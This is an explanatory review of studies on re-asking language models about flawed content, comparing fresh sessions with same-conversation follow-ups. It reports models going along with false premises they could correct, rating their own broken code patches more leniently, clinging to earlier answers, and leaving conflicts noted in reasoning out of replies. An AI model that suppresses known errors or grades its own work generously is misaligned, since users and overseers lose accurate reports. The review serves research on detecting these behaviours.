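# Re-asking language models about flawed content: in a new session or in the same conversation

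## What are the two ways of asking a model again?

Re-asking is a way of finding out whether a language model can recognise an error that it did not mention the first time. People give models reports, code and spreadsheets to summarise, translate or tidy up, and some of that material contains mistakes. If a model doesn't mention a mistake, its reply alone doesn't show why. The model may lack the knowledge to spot the mistake, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. An investigator can try to tell which by asking a second question, either in a new session or later in the same conversation, and the two methods do not always produce the same answer.

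Suppose a user pastes a company's annual report into a chat and asks a model for a summary. The report lists sales of $40 million for the first half of the year and $45 million for the second, but gives the total as $95 million instead of $85 million. The model repeats the wrong total in its summary without comment. An investigator who knows about the error can then ask, "Are the figures in this report correct?" in the same conversation, or she can open a new session, paste the report in again and ask there. In the same conversation, the model also reads the original request and its own summary before answering.

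### What the model receives

A chat model's input is a list of messages, each labeled as a user turn (what the user sent) or an assistant turn (what the model wrote). In a within-conversation re-ask, the investigator types her question under the summary, so the list has three messages. In a fresh-context re-ask, she starts a new conversation, so the list has only one.

| Piece of text | Within-conversation re-ask (three messages) | Fresh-context re-ask (one message) |
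|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this report in three sentences." | Message 1, user turn | Absent |
| The full report, including the 95 million | Message 1, user turn | Message 1, user turn |
| The model's summary, which repeats the 95 million | Message 2, assistant turn | Absent |
| "Are the figures in this report correct?" | Message 3, user turn | Message 1, user turn |

Apart from any standing instructions, which should be the same in both designs, the model receives nothing else. It has no memory between calls beyond the text in the list. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to the interface that programs use to send requests to the company's Claude models, describes that interface as stateless by default, so the sender has to supply the full conversation history with every request. When a conversation feels continuous to a user, a program is sending a slightly longer list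 each time. However, a beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation so that the sender supplies only new messages, and some consumer products carry notes from one session to the next, so a new session can include information from earlier ones.

An investigator building these lists can write the earlier assistant messages herself, so she can alter, shorten or invent the model's first answer. Besides visible text, a model's reply can contain blocks of reasoning, which Anthropic tells developers to send back unchanged. An investigator who copies only the visible summary into message 2 is therefore not quite continuing the original conversation.

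Researchers can't erase a person's memory of a first test the way they can leave earlier messages out of a model's message list, so they wait before testing again. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 radiology experiments and found 68 in which a reader's memory of an image could have affected a second reading. In 46 of those, the experimenters left a gap between viewings, with a median of 14 days. One study they cite found no conscious memory of the images after 50 days, but work on non-medical pictures suggests that memories that last a month may also last a year. Survey respondents can also remember a first test. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, went back to members of a German panel after four months and found that some still remembered their earlier answers, though most did not. Respondents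 who remember can make their opinions look more consistent than they are.

With people, a long wait mostly works but isn't guaranteed to in any one case. With a model, the wait is irrelevant, and it only matters whether the first exchange is in the list of messages it receives. Song (2026) argues in *Cross-Context Review* that a new session is different from taking a break, because it starts without memory of earlier sessions whether a second or a year has passed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used the same property to record a model's confidence in an answer without leaving it any memory of having answered, which they call impossible with human participants.

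Psychologists who run experiments on models already choose between designs like these. Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, describe a software package that can run many trials in one conversation or each trial in its own. Their test of the package suggests that the choice can matter even for a task with no errors in it. They asked models to complete sentences about people with invented names and counted the feminine pronouns. GPT-3.5 used feminine pronouns 64% of the time for names like Corla and 34% for names like Corlak when the trials shared a conversation, compared with 68% and 8% when each trial had its own. The instructions also differed a little between the two runs, so the shared history may not explain the whole difference.

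### Flagging, framing and carryover

The annual report is an example of flawed content, which is a claim, problem, document or piece of code containing an error that the investigator knows about. A model flags the error if its visible reply says the error is there. A model recognises the error if it can tell it from correct content when something prompts it to look. Flagging is good evidence that the model can recognise the error, barring a lucky guess, but a failure to flag it is only weak evidence that the model can't.

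The request for a summary is a framed version, which presents the content with a cue that discourages the model from flagging errors. Here the cue is a routine task, but it could also be an authority who vouches for the figures or a user who sounds sure of them. The neutral version presents the same content and simply asks whether it is correct. Suppressed detection is when a model can recognise an error but does not flag it in the framed version.

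*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 300 false claims, each in two versions. One version presents the claim directly. The other places it in a task with background, an output specification and an instruction that discourages unsolicited comment. The suppression rate is the share of claims corrected in the direct version that the model went along with in the task version. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, this was 259 out of 289. The other 11 claims are excluded because GPT-5.1 missed the error even in the direct version, so it had shown no recognition for the task framing to suppress.

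Asking whether a report is correct also encourages the model to look for mistakes, and a model that found fault with everything would flag every flawed report. To check for this, investigators can ask the same question about a sound twin, a version of the content with the error corrected (here, one in which the total reads 85 million). Any error the model flags in the twin is a false alarm. A model that objected to 80 of 100 flawed reports and to 75 of their twins would have shown very little ability to recognise errors.

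Carryover is any effect of the first exchange on the answer to the second question. A fresh-context re-ask has no carryover because the new session doesn't include the first exchange. Consistency pressure is the part of carryover that pulls the second answer toward the model's first answer. For example, after writing 95 million in its summary, the model may keep treating the figure as right.

### Errors from the user and errors from the model

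In the example, the user supplied the error and the model didn't flag it, but much of the research on re-asking concerns errors the model wrote itself. Within the same conversation, the model has to contradict the user and reveal its earlier omission to flag the user's error, whereas it has to retract a claim to flag its own. This difference largely disappears in a new session, because both kinds of text appear in a user turn.

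*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models reject their own errors in a new session. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across three sets of 500 questions each, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had used to support wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The second question was much narrower than the first because it covered only the false claim, so these percentages don't measure how well the models could find the error in a whole explanation.

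Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the error fixed and changed only the label on it. In one condition a wrong answer sits in the user turn. In the other the same words sit in the assistant turn, as though the model had just written them, and the model carries on from there. Tsui measured the gap as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user turn),

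and found an average of 64.5% across 14 open models of the kind that answer without extended reasoning. Knowledge cannot explain that gap, because the same models corrected the same errors under the other label. But the words were not really the models' own. Text that the tested model wrote itself is on-policy; text that others wrote and placed in its turn is off-policy. When Tsui collected errors that models had actually made and left standing, and presented them as coming from outside, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Many of the rest may be errors that the models simply could not see.

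Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code patches and computer actions, either in a new context or as a follow-up to the assistant turn that contained them. The follow-up ratings were more lenient, especially when the model had written the text itself (on-policy text), and the leniency shrank or vanished when it had not. Telling a model that it was the author did not produce the effect by itself. The weaker effect on off-policy text is in tension with the large gap Tsui found on such text. One possible reason is that Tsui's models were in the middle of a reply and had not been asked to check anything, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a rating. The follow-up question is closer to a re-ask, and the results from it suggest that a study that pastes ready-made flaws into the assistant turn may understate the effect in real conversations.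 The follow-up question is also the only one of the two set-ups that still works with current Claude models, because, according to Anthropic, models after the 4.5 generation reject requests that end in a half-written assistant message.

### Designs in between

An investigator can edit the message list piece by piece instead of keeping or deleting all of it. She can mask only the first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did by replacing it with "xx". Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried larger cuts in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, which studied ordinary conversations rather than planted errors. They replaced every earlier reply with a placeholder or a one-sentence summary, kept only the latest exchange, or deleted everything before the current request. They were concerned about what they call context pollution, the spread of errors and habits of style from a model's earlier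 replies into its later ones. In the annual report example, the placeholder would hide the repeated 95 million but keep the request for a summary.

She can also quote the first exchange inside a single user turn. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models a question with the model's original answer and a rival answer, and asked which was more accurate. For comparison, they sent the rival answer as a user's objection in a follow-up turn. The models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as an objection. Quoting keeps the content of the first answer in the input, but the answer no longer appears as the model's own turn, and no user appears to be objecting to it.

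In Song's method, one session produces a document or a program, and a new session receives only that text and an instruction to review it. Song compared this with a review in the original session, a repeat review in that session, and a review in a new session that also received the original request. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses Song's data, points out that moving from the original session to the text alone changes both the context and whether the reviewer can see the request. For example, a strict fresh-context re-ask about the annual report would not show the reviewer that anyone had wanted a summary.

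### Two quantities a re-ask may estimate

An investigator may want to know whether the model can recognise the error at all. Or she may want to know whether it will admit the error to a user who asks again in the same chat. Write *c* for the flawed content, *f* for the framing request, *a* for the model's first answer and *q* for the neutral question. The two quantities are then

recognition: R = P(flag, given *c* and *q*)

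admission: A = P(flag, given *f*, *c*, *a* and *q*)

where "given" lists what the model has in its input. The fresh-context re-ask estimates R, subject to a check on false alarms, and the within-conversation re-ask estimates A. With the same content and the same question in both, A − R is the net carryover.

Confusing the two can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 errors in new sessions but only 60 when asked in the same conversation. A developer who ran only the second test might conclude that the model can't recognize the other 40 and try to teach it more. But the model flags at least 30 of those 40 in new sessions, so the developer should instead change how it behaves after it has given an answer. A developer who ran only the first test might overestimate how many errors the model will flag for users, who usually ask about a suspicious summary in the same conversation.

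The investigator first wondered whether the model noticed the wrong total while writing the summary, and neither quantity quite measures that. A model may be able to find an error when asked about the figures even if it missed the error during another task. Re-asking within the conversation doesn't show what the model noticed earlier either, because the model reads the list again and writes a new answer. A reply such as "I saw it, but you only asked for a summary" is therefore an explanation composed after the fact. Evidence of what the model noticed has to come from the first pass, either from any reasoning it wrote at the time or, with open models, from measurements of its internal activity like those Chen and colleagues made.

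### Where the two designs differ

The designs differ in four ways, any of which could cause a gap between A and R. The most obvious is that the within-conversation list includes the model's earlier answer. That summary, with its wrong total, comes between the report and the question and can pressure the model to stay consistent with it.

The same conversation also contains the rest of the history, including the request for a summary, which still frames the report when the second question is asked. This history can be long. Song estimates that a typical session that produces a document or program runs to more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with 5,000 or fewer for a review in a new session.

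In a new session, the question "Are the figures in this report correct?" is simply the task. When it follows a summary, it can also suggest that the user has found something wrong, and the model may then report errors more readily in both sound and flawed content. This effect works against consistency pressure, so A and R could be equal even if both effects are present.

Order is another difference between the two methods. Within one conversation, the framed version comes first and the neutral question second, after the model has already worked through the report once. The investigator can reverse the order, but then the model writes its summary after being asked about errors. Separate sessions don't affect each other, so she can run them in any sequence or all at once.

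## Does a neutral question in a new session bring out errors the model had let pass?

It usually does. When researchers give a model the same error with and without a task around it, the model objects more often without the task, and asking directly whether the content is correct tends to help too. The gap varies widely, partly because models differ and partly because researchers differ in how strongly their tasks discourage comment and in what they count as an objection. Nearly all of them run both versions in new sessions, so one answer can't influence the other.

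### Claims the models had made themselves

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected most of their own false claims in a new session. They attributed the original mistakes to the models answering before working through the question. More than 95% of the time, the reply opened with "Yes" or "No", and the explanation then supported that answer. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a US senator who had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it gave his college as Bowdoin.

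The models made far fewer errors when the researchers told them to think step by step. They got every senator question right and missed at most 10% of the prime-number questions. Many current models reason this way before they reply, so the 2023 results are a poor guide to how they perform.

The correct answer in the second session was always no, so for the prime numbers, a tendency to answer no could produce the whole pattern. A model with that tendency would wrongly answer no to "Is 10733 a prime number?" and then correctly answer no to "Is 10733 divisible by 3?" The questions about senators and flight connections are better evidence, because the models answered yes to them first and no afterwards.

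### The same false claim with and without a task

Chen and colleagues tested errors that come from the user, as in the annual report example. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests that each rest on a false premise, and reviewed them all by hand. One request asks what features Tesla's Model S had when it launched in 2008, though the car reached customers in 2012. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received this request alone, it corrected the date. In the task version, the user claimed to be writing a literature review, asked for formal academic prose in LaTeX (a typesetting format) and told the model to stick to exactly what the request outlined. DeepSeek then stated as fact that the car made its public debut in 2008.

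In the task, GPT-5.1 accepted 89.6% of the premises it corrected when they were presented alone, the highest suppression rate of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also exceeded 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 31.0%, and Qwen3.5-Plus's was the lowest, at 19.3%. The number of premises a model corrected alone did not predict its suppression rate. LLaMA3.1-8B, a small open model, corrected exactly as many alone as GPT-5.1, but its suppression rate was 47.4%.

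The bare premises are also phrased as requests, such as "Explain why GPT-4's parameter count reached 10 trillion." The models corrected between 80.0% and 99.0% of these premises without being asked whether they were true, so the gap can't be explained by a pointed question prompting the models to look for errors. This also means the study has no strictly neutral version, so it doesn't estimate how many errors the models would recognise if asked.

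Some of the corrections are weaker evidence of knowledge than they look. The model that judged the replies could count a refusal, or a statement that the claim was impossible to verify, as a correction. Also, 39 of the premises involve product versions that don't exist, as in a request to compare "Gemini 4.5" with "GPT-6.5". A model can't tell an invented version from one that came out after its training. Qwen3.5-9B, the other small open model in the study, accepted these premises in the task more often than any other kind (68.4%, compared with 28.2% for achievements credited to the wrong person).

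### How the counting raises the rate

Chen and colleagues presented each premise once alone and in up to ten versions of a task, with different combinations of background, output format and instructions. They counted a premise as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of these versions. A model that corrected the error in nine versions and fully accepted it in one therefore scored the same as a model that never corrected it.

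The researchers separately tested a single version of the task that combined all the components. The shares were much lower in that test, especially for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Corrected the premise alone | Accepted it in at least one of up to ten task versions | Accepted it in a single task version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
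| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

The middle column is a share of the premises that the model corrected when they were shown alone, and the last column is a share of all 300. This difference has little effect on the comparison, because the models fully accepted at most 5% of the premises shown alone.

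The counting rule can raise a model's score substantially. If a model accepted 4% of task versions at random, the chance that it would accept at least one of ten is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, close to the 31.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored. At 30% per version, the chance is 97%. Real replies aren't independent, because some premises are easier to accept than others, and the median number of versions before the first acceptance was only between 1 and 4. Still, a fairer comparison would have given each bare premise ten wordings as well.

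The effect remains after this correction. GPT-5.1 accepted 0.7% of the bare premises and 30.0% in the single-task version, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 1.3% and 58.3%. These figures are a better measure of how often a model lets an error pass in one ordinary request.

### The instruction not to comment

Chen and colleagues regard the instruction against unsolicited comment as the main cause of suppression, and they tested how much its wording matters. GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of premises with no such instruction and 18.3% with a mild one. When the prompt said there was "no need to verify the basics", the model accepted 61.0%. When the prompt told it to state the claim as fact without caveats or disclaimers, it accepted 90.0%. That last prompt more or less forbids a correction, so a model that doesn't offer one is following its instructions.

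GPT-5.1's figure dropped back down to 38.0% with a harsher prompt to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise. Chen and colleagues suggest that this wording triggered the model's training to refuse suspicious requests.

Other parts of the task do less. Information about who the user was and why they were asking raised acceptance by an average of 0.4 percentage points across six models. A length limit, like the three sentences in the annual report example, added 8.9 points on average, though nothing at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lack of room can't be the whole reason, because DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 42.3% of premises with a limit of 3,000 words and 29.7% with no limit. A plain request for a summary is thus a much weaker frame than the full task versions, and the headline suppression rates probably overstate how often it hides an error. (The premises are also false facts about the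 world, and a wrong total inside a report may behave differently.)

### Does the model "know" while it complies?

Chen and colleagues looked for evidence in Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity that it detected the errors even while accepting them. For 134 premises that the model had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted within a task, they compared its activity in the two conditions.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues found that the hidden states at the tokens of the false claim were almost the same with and without the task, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means that two lists point in the same direction). They also measured the probability the model assigned to the words of the claim. Claims with a lower probability when they stood alone also tended to have a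 lower probability in the task, with a correlation of 0.96. They conclude that the model registers the error in both cases.

These two measurements don't show that the model still registered the errors during the task, because they compare each false claim only with itself. The same words should produce similar hidden states in two settings whether they are true or false, and a sentence with a rare name is surprising in any setting. Each false claim should also be compared with a correct version of the same sentence. If "2008" were more surprising to the model than "2012" in the sentence about the Tesla, and the difference stayed the same during the task, that would be evidence that the model still registered the error.

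Attention measures how much the model draws on each part of its input, here as it prepares the first word of its reply. In the early layers, the false claim received about 0.6 times as much attention in the task as it did alone, and in the late layers 2 to 2.3 times as much. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the end of the prompt split into two distinct groups, one for prompts with the task and one for prompts without it. The researchers think the model settles on compliance in these layers and returns to the false claim too late. But the groups may differ only because of the task text itself. Qwen3.5-9B corrected about half of all the premises even in the task, so comparing those cases with the ones it didn't correct would have helped to separate the two explanations.

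An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states in the two versions of 30 other pairs, then added it at one middle layer while the model answered the task prompts. The model corrected 58.2% of the 134 false premises, all of which it had previously accepted. In a trial on 20 premises, it corrected 50% with the calculated difference and 10% with a random one. The model received no new facts, so the knowledge it needed must have been available to it while the task was still in its input. This doesn't show that it had already judged the premises to be false. The intervention may also have made the model more likely to object to any premise, which the experiment couldn't detect because it tested only false ones. The model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning also fell from 77.6% to 61.0% under the intervention.

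### When the neutral question is "Is this true?"

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is closer to a re-ask because its neutral version asks, "Is the following statement true?" The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and gave them to seven models in five languages. In one framed version, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or resources related to the statement, and in another, a professor asks for academic papers about it. Neither framed version tells the model not to object.

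The models generally pushed back less on these requests than on the direct question, though the gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to the student and the professor contained some pushback. Statements that the user attributed to a textbook drew less pushback than those attributed to a friend. So even a mild framing can make a model less likely to object, but most models still often do.

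The 65.3% includes remarks that a reader could easily miss. The researchers labelled individual phrases and counted as pushback both plain statements that an idea is false and comments that it "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. Of all replies to the two requests, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the affirmation first. Counting only explicit refutations as flagging will therefore show a larger gap between the framed and neutral versions than counting any hedge.

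The stricter definition is supported by an experiment in which 300 people read model replies and rated whether the false statements were accurate. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after replies with only indirect pushback and 46.7% of the time after explicit refutations. The results were similar for German speakers, but Chinese speakers didn't follow the same pattern.

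### Flaws that models state but don't report

The opposite problem arises when researchers read only part of the reply. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed one, which the researchers made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the beam's left end lift off, but in the flawed problem a gauge shows that this end has moved down. The prompt doesn't warn that anything may be wrong, and the model has to finish with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

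Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems between them. All 12 replies mentioned the flaw. In 11, the model corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and gave the status as "solved". A program that read only the status would have missed the error, but an engineer who read the whole reply would have seen it. By the definition used here, the models flagged these errors, so a study that scored only the status would wrongly count them as suppressed detections.

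Other models did miss the flaws or misjudge them. In 14 of the 30 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have revealed the problem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For the beam, it took the faulty gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Yang and Wang used AI raters to sort the replies this way and had no humans validate the results, though they also checked numerically whether the answers fitted a corrected problem. Eight of the 12 misses by the recent models involve the beam, where it is natural to ignore a bad gauge reading and carry on, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

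Models can also leave a conflict out of the reply after mentioning it in their reasoning. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models exam questions they could reliably answer, along with a document that argued for a wrong answer, and asked for a choice and a short justification. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict between the document and what the model otherwise knew. Gemini and two open models pointed it out substantially more often in their reasoning traces, which models write before the reply and chat products often hide. These traces are evidence from the first pass itself that the three models had registered some conflicts they didn't disclose.

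Claude, by contrast, mentioned more conflicts in its replies than in its reasoning, so a model may have noticed an error even if its reasoning doesn't mention it. If a model mentions a conflict in its reasoning but not in its reply, that doesn't necessarily mean it suppressed the conflict. The document contained an argument, and the model may have considered the conflict and decided that the document was right.

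Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use such documents in realistic tasks, like drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. A test built on obvious errors will therefore overestimate how often a model flags subtle ones.

### What the question itself adds

Yang and Wang's second experiment shows that even a small change in wording can make a model more likely to object. They kept the instruction to solve the problem but replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They ran both prompts on four Claude models.

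| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 7 |

Under the new wording, rejections of flawed problems rose to nearly 100%, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. Opus 5 had rejected 23 flawed problems in an earlier run with the original prompt, so some of its change may be chance. Sonnet 5.5 had already rejected 27 of the 30 flawed problems, and the new wording brought it no overall gain. In most of its earlier misses, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so the option to answer "flawed" seems to have made it look for defects as well as report them. If so, its score under the new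 wording includes errors it would not otherwise have noticed.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured the trade-off more directly. They took written explanations of moral judgments and introduced contradictions, invented details or missing steps, and then asked models to find the errors. For the first two kinds of error, the wording of the request made little difference. For missing steps, it made a large one:

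| Prompt | Missing steps detected | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| General request to find errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of the possible types of error | 79% | 20% |
| Specific request to look for missing steps | 90% | 50% |

The list of error types brought out many more real errors without increasing false alarms. The specific request raised detection by another 11 percentage points but false alarms by 30, so much of its effect was to make objections more likely whether or not there was an error. An investigator who used it without sound twins would have seen only the 90% detection rate and judged it the best of the three. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports a similar problem. Making the models begin their replies with "Wait a minute" increased pushback against false statements, for some models to the level reached with the direct question, but some of the increases came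 with more objections to true statements.

Asking a model to check doesn't always overcome a strong frame. When Chen and colleagues added a fact-checking instruction to the task prompts, Qwen3.5-9B corrected only 20.5% of the 134 premises it had previously accepted. With a similar instruction from Yang and Wang, five Claude models rejected 43 of 45 flawed problems. But the Claude models are much stronger, and Yang and Wang's prompts, unlike Chen and colleagues', didn't tell the models to leave out extra comments.

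Occasionally the neutral question reveals less than the task. Luo and colleagues report cases in which a model rated a document as fully plausible when asked about it, but raised the conflict when it had to use the document. They suggest that the two requests may call for different degrees of vigilance. An investigator who relied on the neutral question would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't recognise an error it had flagged during the task.

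Asking again in a new session both removes the original request and adds a question about errors, which limits what it can show about the first reply. Either change could be enough to make the model flag an error. GPT-5.1 corrected far more premises when Chen and colleagues removed the task without asking about errors, and Opus 4.8 rejected far more flawed problems when Yang and Wang kept the task but changed the answer options. So if the model finds the wrong total in the annual report when asked in a new session, it may have noticed the error the first time but not mentioned it because it was asked for a summary, or it may not have checked the addition until it was asked about errors.

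## Does a model stand by its earlier answer when asked again?

A model usually stands by its earlier answer when asked again. It changes the answer less often when it can see it than when it answers afresh, and it tends to rate its own work more generously in the conversation where it produced it. Researchers have measured the influence of the first answer by hiding it, replacing it with a wrong one, or moving it to a different turn. However, a model can change its answer too easily when given a contradicting opinion, and answering "yes" to one question can make it more likely to answer "no" to the next.

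### With and without the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues isolated the effect of showing a model its earlier answer using two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's small open models. They made the wrong option by shifting the true latitude by half its value, aiming for questions the model would get right about 75% of the time.

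In the second turn, the model could change its answer. Half of the trials included its own first reply ("My answer is b"). In the other half, the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and told the model they had done so. The second message also gave another language model's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this advice, which agreed with the first answer, opposed it or, with another "xx", gave no answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

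Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. These averages combine very different results for the three kinds of advice:

| Advice in the second turn | Changed a visible answer | Changed a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | close to 0% |
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The "about 12%" follows from the other figures, since each kind of advice counts equally in the average.

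The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure noise. The model is given no new information and its earlier answer is hidden, so it is answering the question again from scratch. Its choice sometimes changes because the researchers sampled its replies with some randomness and because the second prompt is worded slightly differently. If a model picks one option in 93% of attempts and the other in 7%, two independent attempts will disagree by chance about 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). An investigator who asks about flawed content twice has to allow for such disagreements too.

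Gemma never changed its choice when it received no advice and could see its earlier answer, so seeing the answer eliminated even the random changes. The trials without advice are also the closest to a plain re-ask. The gap of about 12 percentage points between visible and hidden answers in these trials is a better guide to consistency pressure than the 19-point gap between the averages, which opposing advice enlarges.

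Gemma's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters, followed the same pattern. Without advice, its average confidence in its first choice barely changed when that choice was hidden but rose by about 21 percentage points when it was visible. The increase was not based on new evidence, because the letter "b" contains no information about latitudes.

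Hiding the first answer doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate, because a fresh attempt can replace a right answer with a wrong one as well as correct a mistake. A model that is right three-quarters of the time has good reason to keep most of its answers. The pressure to keep the first answer does harm when that answer is wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept their earlier answers more often when those answers were visible than when they were hidden. Both models are well behind current ones. The researchers could afford only 150 questions per combination for o1-preview.

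### When another opinion contradicts the answer

Opposing advice led Gemma to change 39.2% of its answers when its earlier answer was visible to it and 85.0% when that answer was hidden. Showing Gemma its earlier answer therefore made it much more resistant to the advice, but it still gave the advice too much weight.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of option a, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses b. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in a should fall to

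(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, such a fall would leave it about 37% sure of a, and it would switch to b. When the answer was visible, the fall was still twice as large as it should have been, after the researchers adjusted for the boost from seeing the answer.

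Gemma often changed its answer even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time on two-option questions, an accuracy that the prompt described as random chance. It switched more often than not when its confidence in a hidden first answer was below about 77%. It gave advice that agreed with its first answer only about 10% too much weight, so it was not simply deferring to the other model.

These two tendencies can work against each other when a model is asked again in the same conversation. Seeing its earlier answer makes the model more likely to keep it, while any hint of disagreement makes the model more likely to change it. The question "Are the figures in this report correct?" doesn't propose a different answer, so the results for opposing advice apply only to the extent that the model treats the question as a sign of disagreement.

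### Is the model only copying?

A model could produce most of this pattern by repeating the letter in its previous turn, without considering the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task Gemma always gets right, choosing which of two two-digit numbers is even. In one condition, they replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one and left it visible. A model that only copied would keep the wrong answer as often as the right one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the substituted wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was clearly still using the numbers to answer.

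The same result shows that a model, when asked again, can keep an error that appears to be its own. Gemma kept about a quarter of the planted answers in a task it otherwise performs perfectly. But this figure combines all three kinds of advice, so bad advice, rather than the planted answer, may have caused some of those failures.

This test doesn't rule out copying when the model is uncertain. Gemma had no reason to be uncertain about which number was even, but it was often uncertain about latitudes and may have relied on the visible letter for those questions.

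The researchers also considered whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. They invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma could read the facts as well as its first answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the first answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

In a further experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

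### How models rate their own work

The lenient follow-up ratings that Khullar and colleagues found were for longer work, such as summaries and programs, rather than single-letter answers. Ten models rated the same text out of 10, either in a new context (the baseline) or as a follow-up to the assistant turn that contained it (the previous-turn format). In a third, same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it in one reply. The text was identical in each case, so a model's preference for its own style can't explain the differences.

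One experiment used code patches, which are proposed fixes for bugs in real software. Each project's own tests determined whether a patch worked, so the researchers could check whether the ratings still separated sound patches from flawed ones.

They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A ROC curve shows how many working and broken patches a rater would accept at each possible pass mark. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

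When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new context, it ranked about 1 in 100 pairs wrongly (AUC 0.99). The error rate rose to about 8 in 100 when it rated them in a later turn of the same conversation (0.92), and 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same reply (0.89). GPT-5 could nearly always recognise a broken patch in a new context, so the drop in the other formats isn't due to missing knowledge.

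A model that rated all its own work one point too high would have the same AUC, because the ratings would stay in the same order. GPT-5's AUC fell because its ratings of broken patches rose more than its ratings of working ones. This may be partly because working patches already rated near 10 had little room to rise. Even so, if a developer set a pass mark using ratings from new sessions, more broken patches would pass when the model reviewed its own work in the same conversation.

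Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUC of 0.99 when it rated the same GPT-5 patches presented in its own assistant turn. This comparison changes both the rater and whether the rater wrote the patches, but across other pairings of models the effect was also strongest when a model rated its own output. The effect did not appear for every model in every task, and it sometimes appeared with text the model had not written, particularly when models rated the risk of actions on a computer.

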